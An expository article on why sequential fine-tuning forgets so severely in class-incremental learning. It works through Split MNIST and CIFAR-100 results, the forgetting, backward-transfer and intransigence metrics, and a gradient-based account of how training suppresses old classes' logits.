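# Why sequential fine-tuning forgets so severely when new classes are added

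## What sequential fine-tuning is, and what changes when classes are added

Sequential fine-tuning means training one neural network on several tasks in turn. Training on each new task starts with the weights from the previous task and minimises the ordinary training loss on the new data alone. In this literature, a task is a group of classes whose training examples arrive together and are then no longer available. The method works well when only the newest task matters, and engineers routinely use it to adapt a network trained on one collection of images to another. It is a poor choice when the network must also keep its old classes, because the network usually ends up recognising only the last group it learned. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference.

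The obvious remedy for forgetting is to keep all the data and retrain from scratch. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that practitioners in industry tend to do this, at considerable cost. Sometimes it is not possible, and *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of robots with too little storage and patient data that cannot legally be kept. Researchers use sequential fine-tuning as a baseline to show what happens when nothing is done about forgetting, and hardly anyone proposes it as a solution in such cases. Papers label it "None", "FT", "naive" or the lower bound.

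The usual small-scale demonstration uses Split MNIST. MNIST is a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, and Split MNIST divides the ten digits into five pairs. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) used the fixed order 0/1, 2/3, 4/5, 6/7, 8/9, while *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) drew the pairs at random for each run. In the fixed order, the network first trains on about 12,000 images of zeros and ones, which are not used in training again. It then does the same with each later pair, ending with the eights and nines.

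After the last pair, the experimenter tests the network on all ten digits. Sequential fine-tuning finishes near 20% accuracy. Joint training, which trains the same network on the data of all classes together, reaches about 98% and is the usual upper reference point. Van de Ven and colleagues gave both methods the same total number of updates, so the gap comes from the order of the data rather than the size of the network or the amount of training.

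### The network and its loss

It helps to cut the network in two, as Masana and colleagues do. The feature extractor $f$, with weights $\phi$, is everything before the last layer, and it turns an input $x$ into a vector of features $h$. The output layer holds one weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$ and turns the features into one raw score per class, the logit $z_c$:

$$h = f(x;\phi), \qquad z_c = w_c^{\top} h.$$

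Most implementations also add a constant to each logit. In the Split MNIST network of van de Ven and colleagues, which has two hidden layers of 400 units, $h$ is a list of 400 numbers. The feature extractor has about 474,000 weights and the ten-class output layer about 4,000, so the five tasks share nearly all of the network's weights.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss penalises a low probability for the correct class $y$:

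$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y.$$

Here $S$ is the set of classes the probabilities are computed over. With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the loss is 0.17 if the first class is correct. Since the probabilities always sum to one, training can reduce the loss on an image of a 2 by raising the logit for 2 or by lowering any other logit.

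When new classes arrive, the feature extractor stays the same size and the output layer gains a weight vector for each one. Alternatively, the network can have all ten outputs from the start and leave the later ones unused until their classes arrive. Van de Ven and colleagues compared the two approaches and found little difference in performance.

The choice of $S$ matters more. It can contain every class so far or only the classes of the current task. Masana and colleagues found that using only the current classes causes significantly less forgetting when the network has no stored examples. The Split MNIST experiments above use every class so far. While the network trains on twos and threes, no image is labelled 0 or 1, so the weight vectors $w_0$ and $w_1$ enter the loss only through the denominator, and a high score for an old class never lowers the loss.

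### The same digits, three different questions

The problem's difficulty depends heavily on what the model has to answer at test time. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) showed that the same sequence of digit pairs can pose three different problems. Suppose a network has been trained on all five pairs in the fixed order and then receives an image of a 3.

| Setting | Question at test time | Usual output layer |
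|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental learning | This image is from the pair 2/3. Which of the two is it? | A separate pair of outputs for each task |
| Domain-incremental learning | The pair is unknown. Is this the first or second digit of its pair (here, even or odd)? | One pair of outputs that all tasks share |
| Class-incremental learning | The pair is unknown. Which of the ten digits is it? | Ten outputs, one per digit |

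Blind guessing gives 50% in the first two settings and 10% in the last. Domain-incremental learning suits problems in which the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change, such as driving in different weather. Class-incremental learning is the setting in which sequential fine-tuning collapses most completely, and the product rule of probability gives a first idea of what is special about it:

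$$p(3 \mid x) = p(\text{pair } 2/3 \mid x)\; p(3 \mid x, \text{pair } 2/3).$$

In task-incremental learning, the experimenter supplies the pair, so the first factor is 1 and the model only has to learn the second. A class-incremental learner has to learn both. It must tell a 3 from a 2, which it was trained to do, but also a 3 from a 1, even though those two digits were never in the training data at the same time.

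In task-incremental learning, usually only the current task's outputs are active during training, so the old weight vectors drop out of the loss. Higher scores than in other settings therefore reflect both an easier problem and a less disruptive training procedure, and the published averages do not separate the two effects. The task label also makes it possible to train a separate network for each task, which avoids forgetting entirely.

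### What sequential fine-tuning leaves out

Sequential fine-tuning has no memory mechanism, that is, no source of old inputs for later training. Such a source can be a buffer of stored examples or a generative model, a second network that produces imitation examples of the old classes. Mixing stored or generated examples into later training is called replay.

Hsu and colleagues sorted methods by whether they have such a mechanism. The group that does includes simple rehearsal, in which half of every training batch comes from the buffer; two forms of generative replay; and gradient episodic memory, which uses stored examples to constrain each update so that the loss on those examples does not rise. The other group includes plain fine-tuning and several methods that try to protect old knowledge without any old inputs.

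Methods in the group without memory store no earlier inputs, but some keep an old value and an importance score for every weight. To make the comparison fair, Hsu and colleagues gave simple rehearsal the same space, about 1.1 million numbers, enough for some 1,100 images.

Those importance scores belong to weight penalties, another thing that sequential fine-tuning lacks. A weight penalty adds a term to the loss that grows as the weights leave their old values:

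$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \Omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2,$$

where $\theta_i$ is a weight of the network and $\Omega_i$ is its estimated importance for earlier tasks. The simplest version treats all weights as equally important. Elastic weight consolidation, a widely used version, estimates from the old task how much a small change in each weight would affect the loss.

Distillation lets the weights change but helps preserve the network's behaviour by adding a loss that trains it to reproduce the outputs of a saved copy of the old network. Learning without Forgetting compares the two networks' outputs on the new task's images, so it needs no old data. Other methods give each task its own part of the network, for instance by switching off a different random subset of hidden units for each task. These methods require knowing the task at test time, which class-incremental learning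 doesn't provide, so the model would first have to infer it.

Sequential fine-tuning has none of these safeguards, which puts it at the plastic extreme of the trade-off between stability (keeping what was learned) and plasticity (being able to learn what is new). The loss on the eights and nines does not depend on whether the network still recognises a zero, so old knowledge survives only where the new updates happen to leave it intact. A network that stops learning after its first pair is at the stable extreme. It would also score about 20% on Split MNIST, because it would recognise only zeros and ones, so average accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two failures.

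"Plastic" here describes the training objective and does not guarantee that the network will keep learning well. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi cite evidence that long sequences of tasks can themselves reduce a network's ability to learn.

### From addition facts to image classes

Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, described this trade-off as a "stability-plasticity dilemma" before the experiments that made forgetting notorious. A recognition system must be able to learn about significant new events yet remain stable when events are irrelevant or endlessly repeated. Their design paired a subsystem for familiar patterns with another that detects unfamiliar ones and triggers a search for a new category. Without the second subsystem, they argued, the first would be either too rigid to form new categories or so unstable that it kept recoding the old ones.

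Networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce error, had no such mechanism. People knew that new learning would disturb old learning in these networks, but some expected the damage to be mild. Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the effects of the many small weight changes on earlier tasks would mostly cancel out.

McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 that a neural network can lose what it has learned when it trains on something new. French (1999) describes their experiment in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. A network trained on the 17 addition facts that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly. It then trained on the 17 facts that involve a two. Within one to five learning trials, its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by 15 trials the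 network got none of the ones right. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually, which is why the network's forgetting is called "catastrophic".

This was not class-incremental learning in the modern sense, because nearly every old answer was still correct for something in the new data. The ones facts have answers from 2 to 10, and the twos facts have answers from 3 to 11. Evidently, severe forgetting can occur even when most old answers remain in training, though removing them may well make it worse.

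Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in networks that studied items one after another. The networks also did not steadily improve at telling studied items from new ones as they learned, and none of the variants Ratcliff tried solved either problem. French attributed the forgetting to the single set of shared weights, which also lets such networks generalise.

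Deep networks had the same problem, and research on it shifted to image classification. *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) says that a class-incremental learner must train on a stream in which different classes appear at different times, provide a competitive classifier for all classes seen so far at any moment, and keep its computing and memory needs bounded or nearly so. The memory limit rules out the trivial solution of storing all the data and retraining on it. Sequential fine-tuning can train on such a stream within these limits, but it does not produce a competitive classifier for all the classes seen so far.

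Their own method, iCaRL, added stored examples and a distillation loss to the fine-tuning step. At test time, it bypassed the output layer and assigned each image to the class whose stored examples had average features most similar to the image's. Their reason was that the weight vectors $w_c$ are separate from the feature extractor, so every weight vector has to change whenever the features do, or the outputs shift uncontrollably.

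Sequential fine-tuning may fail on old classes for several reasons, and researchers still disagree about how much each contributes. Training on new classes may push down the logits of the old ones, so that an old class scores below the new ones even if the features still identify it. The updates may also overwrite shared weights that the old classes depended on, so that an old image no longer produces features that its class's weight vector can use. Much of the failure may also involve no forgetting. If a network learns digits in pairs and never trains on a 1 and a 2 together, it never learns what separates them, and would confuse them even if it kept everything it had learned about each pair.

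## How the severity of forgetting is measured, and what benchmarks report

The common measures of forgetting are all calculated from one table of test accuracies. After each task, the experimenter tests the network on held-out examples from every task so far and records $a_{t,j}$, the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $t$. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, objected that most papers reported only average performance across tasks. They recorded the whole table, including accuracy on tasks the network had not yet trained on. Testing more than once per task adds rows and shows how quickly accuracy on an old task falls.

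Each entry depends on which answers the network may choose from. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) made this part of the definition. In class-incremental learning, a network that labels a 3 as an 8 makes an error on the pair 2/3. In task-incremental learning, the same network can choose only between 2 and 3 for that image, so it may well get it right.

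Suppose a network learns each of the five digit pairs of Split MNIST to 99% accuracy and loses it completely when it trains on the next pair. In class-incremental learning its table looks like this, in per cent:

| Last pair trained on | 0/1 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 6/7 | 8/9 | Average of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 99 | | | | | 99.0 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 99 | | | | 49.5 |
| 4/5 | 0 | 0 | 99 | | | 33.0 |
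| 6/7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 | | 24.8 |
| 8/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 19.8 |

### From the table to a single number

The usual summary is the average of a row,

$$A_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} a_{t,j}.$$

Average accuracy after the last of $T$ tasks, $A_T$, is called final average accuracy, and this is normally what "accuracy" means in a results table. The network above scores 19.8%. When tasks differ in size, Masana and colleagues weight each task's accuracy by its number of classes.

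Average incremental accuracy is the mean of the row averages:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t.$$

The measure comes to 45.2% for the same network. The network kept only one pair in five, though the figure might suggest that it kept nearly half of what it learned. The early rows pull the mean up, because the first row always contains a single newly learned task and nothing to forget. The measure still makes sense for a system that people use throughout its training.

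Neither average distinguishes a network that loses old tasks from one that fails to learn new ones. Chaudhry and colleagues proposed two further measures for this purpose. Forgetting is the drop from the best accuracy the network ever had on a task to its final accuracy on it, averaged over all tasks but the last:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{j \le t < T} a_{t,j} - a_{T,j}\Big).$$

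Intransigence is the inability to learn a new task. It compares the network with a reference model trained on the data of all tasks up to $t$ together, whose accuracy on task $t$ is $a^{*}_{t}$:

$$I_t = a^{*}_{t} - a_{t,t}.$$

Lower is better for both, and both can be negative. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had earlier defined backward transfer, which compares the final accuracy on each task with the accuracy immediately after learning it:

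$$B = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(a_{T,j} - a_{j,j}\big).$$

A positive value means later training helped the earlier tasks. A large negative value is called catastrophic forgetting. Some papers also report the average learning accuracy, $D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_j a_{j,j}$, which is the accuracy on each task right after training on it, averaged over all tasks. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024) uses it to measure how well a model learns new tasks.

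The table below compares the network above with one that learns zeros and ones to 99% and then stops learning. It assumes that the reference model gets 98% on the last pair.

| Measure | Keeps only the newest pair | Keeps only the first pair |
|---|---|---|
| Final average accuracy | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| Average incremental accuracy | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| Forgetting | 99 points | 0 points |
| Backward transfer | −99 points | 0 points |
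| Average learning accuracy | 99% | 19.8% |
| Intransigence on the last pair | −1 point | 98 points |

The forgetful network scores slightly better on intransigence than it would if it only matched the reference model. This is because it only ever answers 8 or 9, which makes the last pair easier to classify than it is for a reference model choosing among all ten digits. Sequential fine-tuning would therefore appear to work very well if we measured only how well it learns new tasks.

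Three of the measures are tied together by definition:

$$A_T = D + \frac{T-1}{T}\,B.$$

In the example, $99 - 0.8 \times 99 = 19.8$. When a paper reports two of the figures, readers can use the identity to calculate the third.

Forgetting and backward transfer can differ in size. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a network whose accuracy on its first task goes from 70% to 80%, then 60%, then 50% as it learns three more. Forgetting is the drop from the peak, 30 points, while backward transfer is the change from the first value, −20 points. They prefer measuring from the peak because it takes the temporary improvement into account. The choice rarely matters for sequential fine-tuning in class-incremental learning, because accuracy on a task normally peaks right after training on it, which makes the two measures equal in size and opposite in sign.

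The same name can also refer to different formulas. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on classifying malware, averages the change in accuracy after each later task instead of using only the change after the last one. For the task that went from 70% to 50%, this gives −6.7 points instead of −20. Averaging therefore makes a gradual decline look much milder, although an immediate and total loss looks the same under both formulas.

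Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also defined forward transfer as the accuracy on a task just before training on it, minus the accuracy of an untrained network. This measure has little use in class-incremental learning. Training does not push a class's logit up until examples of that class appear, so a network's accuracy on future classes is normally close to zero regardless of its features.

### Why a score near 100/T means that only the last task is left

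If a network has accuracy $q$ on the last task and zero on all the others, its final average accuracy over $T$ tasks is $q/T$. When accuracy on the last task is nearly perfect, the average is about 20% for five tasks, 10% for ten and 5% for twenty. Khademi Nori and Kim (2024), in *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*, propose $100/T$ percent as an upper bound for methods of this kind.

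The average score alone does not show that the network retained only the last task, since a network with 20% accuracy on every pair would have the same average. A forgetting figure or the last row of the table distinguishes the two cases. In *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, and tested it on held-out images of 0 to 4. It classified every one of these images as one of the new digits.

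Accuracy on old classes also ends up below chance. Random guessing among ten digits would get 10% of the zeros right, but the collapsed network gets none. Its overall accuracy of 20% is twice the chance level only because it still classifies eights and nines almost perfectly.

Papers often plot $A_t$ against the number of tasks, and for sequential fine-tuning the curve falls steeply and then flattens. The division by $T$ explains this shape. A network that loses each task as soon as it trains on the next would produce such a curve, even though it looks like gradual forgetting, because one task's accuracy is averaged over a growing number of tasks. Masana and colleagues tested sequential fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, with 500 training and 100 test images per class. They divided it into ten tasks of ten classes and trained ResNet-32, a standard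 image network, from scratch. It scored 80.7% after the first task, 27.9% after the third, 9.0% after the ninth and 7.9% after the tenth. Dividing 80.7 by 3, 9 and 10 gives 26.9, 9.0 and 8.1, so the measured curve is very close to that of a network that retains only the latest task.

### Scores on the standard benchmarks

Every study that uses the usual set-up reports nearly the same result on Split MNIST. van de Ven and Tolias found an accuracy of 19.9% for sequential fine-tuning and 97.9% for joint training, averaged over 20 runs. They trained on each pair of digits for 2,000 updates of 128 images each, or about 21 passes through the data. They used Adam, an optimiser (a rule that turns gradients into weight changes) that adapts the step size for each weight.

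Hsu and colleagues trained a network of the same size for four passes per pair and tried three optimisers. Adam gave 19.7%, plain stochastic gradient descent 19.5% and Adagrad, which takes smaller steps for weights that have already had large gradients, 19.8%. Joint training gave 97.5%. Training five times as long or changing the optimiser made a difference of less than half a point.

Hidekel and Raviv still found 19.7% accuracy in June 2026, with 99.6 points of forgetting. Since no task can start above 100%, a mean drop of 99.6 points leaves the older pairs with an average accuracy of at most 0.4%. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection of photographs with only ten classes, a small convolutional network ended at 17.5% accuracy after five tasks, with 85.8 points of forgetting.

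Khademi Nori and Kim ran each of four benchmarks ten times. The fourth, CORe50, consists of video frames of household objects. The last column of the table shows the fine-tuning score multiplied by the number of tasks, which equals the accuracy on the last task if the network scores zero on all the others.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Sequential fine-tuning | Joint training | Fine-tuning score × tasks |
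|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 19.9% | 98.2% | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 18.7% | 82.1% | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 8.0% | 54.1% | 79.6 |
| CORe50 | 5 | 18.7% | 71.9% | 93.3 |

All four products are plausible accuracies for a single task. The figure for CIFAR-100 is close to the 80.7% that Masana and colleagues measured after one task of ten classes. CIFAR-100 has twice as many tasks as MNIST, and each is harder to learn, so its 8% accuracy is not evidence of worse forgetting than the 20% on MNIST. The gap between joint training and sequential fine-tuning does differ. It is 46 points on CIFAR-100, where joint training reaches only 54%, and 78 points on MNIST.

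One exception to this pattern is Van de Ven and Tolias's result on permuted MNIST, in which every task contains all ten digits but scrambles the pixels in its own fixed way. In the class-incremental version, the model must identify both the digit and the scrambling, which makes 100 classes across ten tasks. Sequential fine-tuning scored 17.3%, against 97.6% for joint training. Perfect accuracy on the last task would contribute only 10 points, so at least 7 must come from older tasks. New training may have done less damage here because scrambled images from different tasks have little in common.

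Chaudhry and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 38.0% on Split MNIST, nearly twice the usual figure, with 62 points of forgetting and 29 points of intransigence. Because the reference model cannot exceed 100%, their network got at most 71% on its last pair of classes, and the four older pairs must have averaged about 30% or more. Their network therefore kept more of the old tasks than those in the studies that found 20%, though it learned less of the new one. They used Adam with the same learning rate as those studies, and 256 units per layer instead of 400. Another detail of the training may explain the difference, such as which outputs the loss includes. That choice does matter on CIFAR-100, where Masana and colleagues raised the final score from 7.9% to 10.1% by not updating the old classes' output weights.

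### The three settings side by side

The comparison across settings is the best-known result in this literature, and it is easy to misread. The Split MNIST figures below are from van de Ven and Tolias, and the Split CIFAR-100 figures are from van de Ven and colleagues, who randomly divided the 100 classes into ten tasks of ten classes each and averaged over ten runs.

| Benchmark and setting | Sequential fine-tuning | Joint training | Blind guessing |
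|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, task-incremental | 87.2% | 99.7% | 50% |
| Split MNIST, domain-incremental | 59.2% | 98.4% | 50% |
| Split MNIST, class-incremental | 19.9% | 97.9% | 10% |
| Split CIFAR-100, task-incremental | 61.4% | 78.8% | 10% |
| Split CIFAR-100, domain-incremental | 18.4% | 46.9% | 10% |
| Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental | 7.7% | 49.8% | 1% |

In domain-incremental learning on Split MNIST, the network retained, on average, nothing useful about the older pairs of digits, even though its score lies about midway between those for the other two settings. A network that gets 99% on the last pair and does no better than guessing on the four older ones would score $(99 + 4 \times 50)/5 = 59.8\%$, almost exactly what van de Ven and Tolias measured. Accuracy could still be above 50% on some older pairs and below it on others. It can fall below 50% when a new pair teaches the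 network to give the opposite answer for a similar-looking digit.

The CIFAR-100 results are similar. If accuracy is 77% on the last task, as the class-incremental score suggests, and at the 10% chance level on the nine older tasks, the domain-incremental average would be 16.7%. The measured value is 18.4%. Most of the difference between the domain- and class-incremental scores therefore comes from chance accuracy on forgotten tasks, which is 50% or 10% in the domain-incremental setting but zero when the network can answer with a newer class.

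In task-incremental learning, by contrast, the measured scores are 87.2% on Split MNIST and 61.4% on Split CIFAR-100, well above the 59.8% and 16.7% that the same calculation would predict for a network that had lost its older tasks. The network evidently keeps much of its ability to tell classes apart within an old task when each task has its own outputs and the experimenter tells it which task each test example belongs to.

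Scores also vary more between studies in task-incremental learning than in class-incremental learning. For sequential fine-tuning on task-incremental Split MNIST, van de Ven and colleagues found 84.3% and Hidekel and Raviv 92.2%. Hsu and colleagues found 93.5% with Adam and about 98% with either of the other optimisers, so changing the optimiser removed more than two-thirds of the errors. In class-incremental learning, the scores were all between 19.5% and 19.9%. Once accuracy on old tasks reaches zero, it cannot fall further, so a class-incremental score at this level cannot show whether one network was damaged more than another. Two networks that both score 20% might still differ greatly in how well they distinguish an old pair of classes when their answers are restricted to that pair.

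### What the forgetting measure also includes

Masana and colleagues object to using the forgetting measure in class-incremental learning. The problem gets harder as classes accumulate, because there are more wrong answers to choose from, so accuracy on an old task would fall even if the network had kept everything. The measure counts this fall as forgetting, so Masana and colleagues used average accuracy as their main metric. They describe forgetting and intransigence as measures for task-incremental learning, although Chaudhry and colleagues reported them in both settings and argued that class-incremental learning was the more realistic test.

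Joint training can be used to estimate the size of the effect, because it involves no loss of data. On Split CIFAR-100 it scores 78.8% when the model is given the task and 49.8% when the model has to choose among all 100 classes. A network that began with 79% on its first ten classes and ended up matching joint training on all 100 would show about 29 points of "forgetting". The comparison is rough, since the two joint networks had different output layers, but it suggests that a substantial part of an 80-point drop on CIFAR-100 would have happened even with joint training. On Split MNIST the corresponding difference is less than two points, so the objection barely applies to the 99.6 points that Hidekel and Raviv measured there.

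One way around the problem is to compare the network with a jointly trained one at the same stage. After each new task, Masana and colleagues retrained on all the data so far, starting from the previous weights, which gives a reference value for every row of the table. Van de Ven and colleagues trained jointly only once, on all the data, so their joint score is a reference only for the final row.

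The forgetting measure can also make a result look better than it is, because a network can't forget more than it learned. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Chaudhry and colleagues, sequential fine-tuning showed 36 points of forgetting in both the task-incremental and class-incremental settings, but final accuracy was 44.4% in the first and 10.2% in the second. Assuming that each task peaked right after training, the identity given earlier puts average learning accuracy at about 77% when the network was given the task and 43% when it was not, so the same forgetting score represents a larger share of what the class-incremental network had learned.

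A method can have an excellent forgetting score and still be a poor classifier. In one comparison on Split MNIST, a weight penalty cut forgetting from 62 points to 8, but intransigence, the inability to learn new tasks, rose from 29 points to 77.

### Experimental choices that change the scores

Longer training on each task tends to increase measured forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato showed this with 20 tasks made from MNIST digits, each using a different rotation angle and 1,000 training images. All tasks shared the same ten classes, so this was not class-incremental learning. Plain sequential training ended at 53% accuracy with a backward transfer of −8 points after one pass through each task, compared with 43% and −40 points after five passes.

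Those two figures imply that average learning accuracy rose from about 61% to 81%. Some of the extra forgetting therefore reflects better learning, because there was more accuracy to lose. But final accuracy also fell, so the longer training did harm performance on the older tasks. Training length could also explain why van de Ven and Tolias found a lower task-incremental score with Adam on Split MNIST than Hsu and colleagues, who used about a fifth as many passes.

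The number of tasks changes the score even when the network fails in the same way. A network that learns 100 classes but retains only the last task can score at most 20% if the classes arrive in five tasks, 10% in ten and 5% in twenty. Average incremental accuracy also falls, though less. In the idealised case of 99% accuracy on the newest task and zero on the rest, it drops from 45% with five tasks to 29% with ten. Results from short and long sequences can't be compared without allowing for this.

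When tasks differ in size, the score also depends on whether classes or tasks are weighted equally. Besides ten equal tasks, Masana and colleagues used a version of CIFAR-100 that starts with 50 classes and then adds ten tasks of five classes each. If every class has the same weight, a network that keeps only the newest task can score at most 5%, while one that stops learning after the first task can score up to 50%. If every task has the same weight, both can score at most 9.1%. Weighting classes equally can therefore make a method that stops learning after a large first task look good at preventing forgetting.

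Masana and colleagues found that methods that store examples generally did better when the first task had 50 classes, probably because the larger variety of images produced more useful features. The improvement was especially large for a simple baseline that freezes the feature extractor after the first task and trains only the output layer. They advise including this baseline in any experiment that begins with a large first task or a pretrained network, because a good score may otherwise come more from the starting features than from the method meant to prevent forgetting.

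Pretraining affects some of the standard figures. In the Split CIFAR-100 experiments of van de Ven and colleagues, the network's five convolutional layers were pretrained on CIFAR-10, which has similar images but no classes in common with CIFAR-100. The researchers froze these layers during the ten tasks because every method they compared did as well or better that way. Their sequential fine-tuning baseline therefore updated only the two hidden layers after them and the output layer, so none of its forgetting came from changes to the convolutional layers.

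Masana and colleagues trained from scratch to keep the effects of pretraining out of the comparison. In the task-incremental setting, their fine-tuned network ended at 38.3% on ten tasks of CIFAR-100, compared with 61.4% for the partly pretrained and frozen network. The networks and training schedules also differed, so pretraining may not account for the whole 23-point gap. In the class-incremental setting, where the networks had to choose among all 100 classes, the gap nearly vanished, with the fine-tuned network at 7.9% and the partly pretrained one at 7.7%.

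## The view that training on new classes pushes the old classes' outputs down

The collapsed network never predicts the old labels, so its accuracy on the old classes is worse than blind guessing. Lost knowledge alone would not obviously cause this. One explanation is that the loss function trains the network not to predict those labels. While the network learns to classify twos and threes, 0 and 1 are always wrong answers, and every update makes the network less likely to output them.

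### The push on a single logit

In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss for an image with correct class $y$ is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j \in S} e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $z_k$ is $e^{z_k}$ divided by the sum, which is just $p_k$. The term $-z_y$ contributes $-1$ if $k$ is the correct class and nothing otherwise. The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k,$$

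where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class.

Gradient descent raises the correct class's logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowers each other logit in proportion to its own class's predicted probability. The logit for 3 falls when the network trains on a 2 and rises when it trains on a 3. The logit for 0 only falls, because no image in the new data has that label.

Since $z_k = w_k^{\top} h$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weight vector of an old class by

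$$\Delta w_k = -\eta\, p_k\, h.$$

### From new images to old ones

Lower scores for 0 and 1 on an image of a 2 do no harm in themselves. The trouble is that old images use the same weight vectors. Suppose an image of a zero produces the features $h'$, and the feature extractor stays as it is. The step on the new image then changes the old image's score for class $k$ by

$$\Delta z_k = -\eta\, p_k\,(h \cdot h').$$

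In many image networks, the last hidden layer sets negative values to zero. No feature is then negative, so the dot product $h \cdot h'$ of the two images' features is positive whenever the images share an active feature, and zero otherwise. When it is positive, each training step on the new image also lowers the old classes' scores on the old image, including the score of its correct class.

For example, suppose a network has finished training on classes 0 and 1 and is starting on 2 and 3. The next training image is a 2, and the network gives each of the four classes a probability of 0.25. The learning rate is 0.1, and the dot product of this image with the old image is 0.6.

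| Class | $p_k - y_k$ | Change in score on the old image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | −0.015 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.015 |
| 2 | −0.75 | +0.045 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.015 |

If the next image is a 3 and the other numbers stay the same, classes 2 and 3 swap places in the table. After both images, the scores for 0 and 1 have each fallen by 0.03, and the scores for 2 and 3 have each risen by 0.03. Each old class's score has fallen by 0.06 relative to each new one's, and half of that comes from the new classes' scores rising.

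Most implementations also add a constant to each logit, which makes this worse. An old class's constant falls by $\eta p_k$ (here 0.025) at every step, lowering the class's score on every image, regardless of the image's features.

The gap between the outputs for classes 0 and 1 on the old image has not changed, because both classes had the same probability on the new images. This may partly explain why a network that scores zero on an old task in class-incremental learning can still do well when choosing only among that task's classes.

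### Why the push fades

The push is proportional to $p_k$, so it weakens as the old classes become less likely. Once the probability of class 0 on a new image has dropped from 0.25 to 0.01, the same step lowers class 0's score on the old image by only 0.0006.

A simplified calculation shows how far the scores can move in total. Suppose that the features stay fixed, that all new images have a dot product of 1 with one another and 0.6 with the old image, and that there are no added constants. (This ignores how the network learns to tell a 2 from a 3.) Let $g$ be the lead of the new classes' logits over the old ones on a new image, starting from zero. After $n$ pairs of images, one 2 and one 3, it follows approximately

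$$g + e^{g} = 1 + 0.2\,n.$$

| Pairs of new images | Lead of the new classes on new images | Loss of the old classes on the old image |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 2,500 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| 25,000 | 8.5 | 5.1 |

With ten times as much training, the old classes lose only about 1.4 more on the old image. If class 0 initially led the new classes by 3 on that image, the network would start to misclassify it after about 760 pairs. With a lead of 10, the network would still classify it correctly after any realistic amount of training. Whether the push alone can make the network forget a class therefore depends on how much the old and new features overlap and how large the old class's lead was.

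With the Adam optimiser, the old classes' scores could keep falling long after their probabilities have become tiny. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, which would cancel much of the shrinkage in the gradient as those probabilities fall.

The collapse does not require long training. Khawand and Colliaux (2026), in *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning*, divided CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes and trained on each image only once, in batches of ten, which gives 250 updates per task. Sequential fine-tuning with plain gradient descent ended at 3.7% accuracy, the same score as a network with 74% accuracy on the last task and zero on the rest. The same network reached 49.7% with ordinary offline training. The features were also free to change in this experiment, so the push on the output layer may not account for all of the forgetting.

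The push also acts on the features. The gradient of the loss with respect to $h$ is $\sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,w_k$, so training moves the features of a new image away from the old classes' weight vectors. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, studied the consequences in a simplified model where each pattern the network detects has its own direction in feature space, and training adjusts these directions directly rather than through the earlier layers. If a pattern occurs in the new images, training on them moves its direction away from the old classes' weight vectors. An old image that contains the same pattern then scores lower for its own class, even if that class's weight vector has not changed.

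In this model, too, the effect fades as $p_k$ falls. Masip and colleagues contrast this with squared-error loss, where the pressure depends on the old class's raw score rather than its probability. They suggest that cross-entropy may cause milder forgetting of features, provided the classes are separable enough for the network to be confident about the new images.

### The errors the network makes

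If training pushes old outputs down and new ones up, the network should misclassify old images as new classes rather than scatter its errors over all the other classes. A confusion matrix shows whether this happens. It has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and a perfect classifier fills only the diagonal.

Masana and colleagues plotted such matrices for CIFAR-100, both by class and by task. For sequential fine-tuning, almost all predictions fall in the columns of the last task, whatever the true class. This tendency to assign inputs of any class to the most recently learned classes is called recency bias. Mixing 2,000 stored examples into later training made the bias much weaker but did not eliminate it.

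The confusion matrices fit this view well, but they can't establish that lowered outputs cause the forgetting. If training on new classes had instead scrambled the features of old images, the network would probably also assign those images to the new classes, because the new classes have the highest scores overall.

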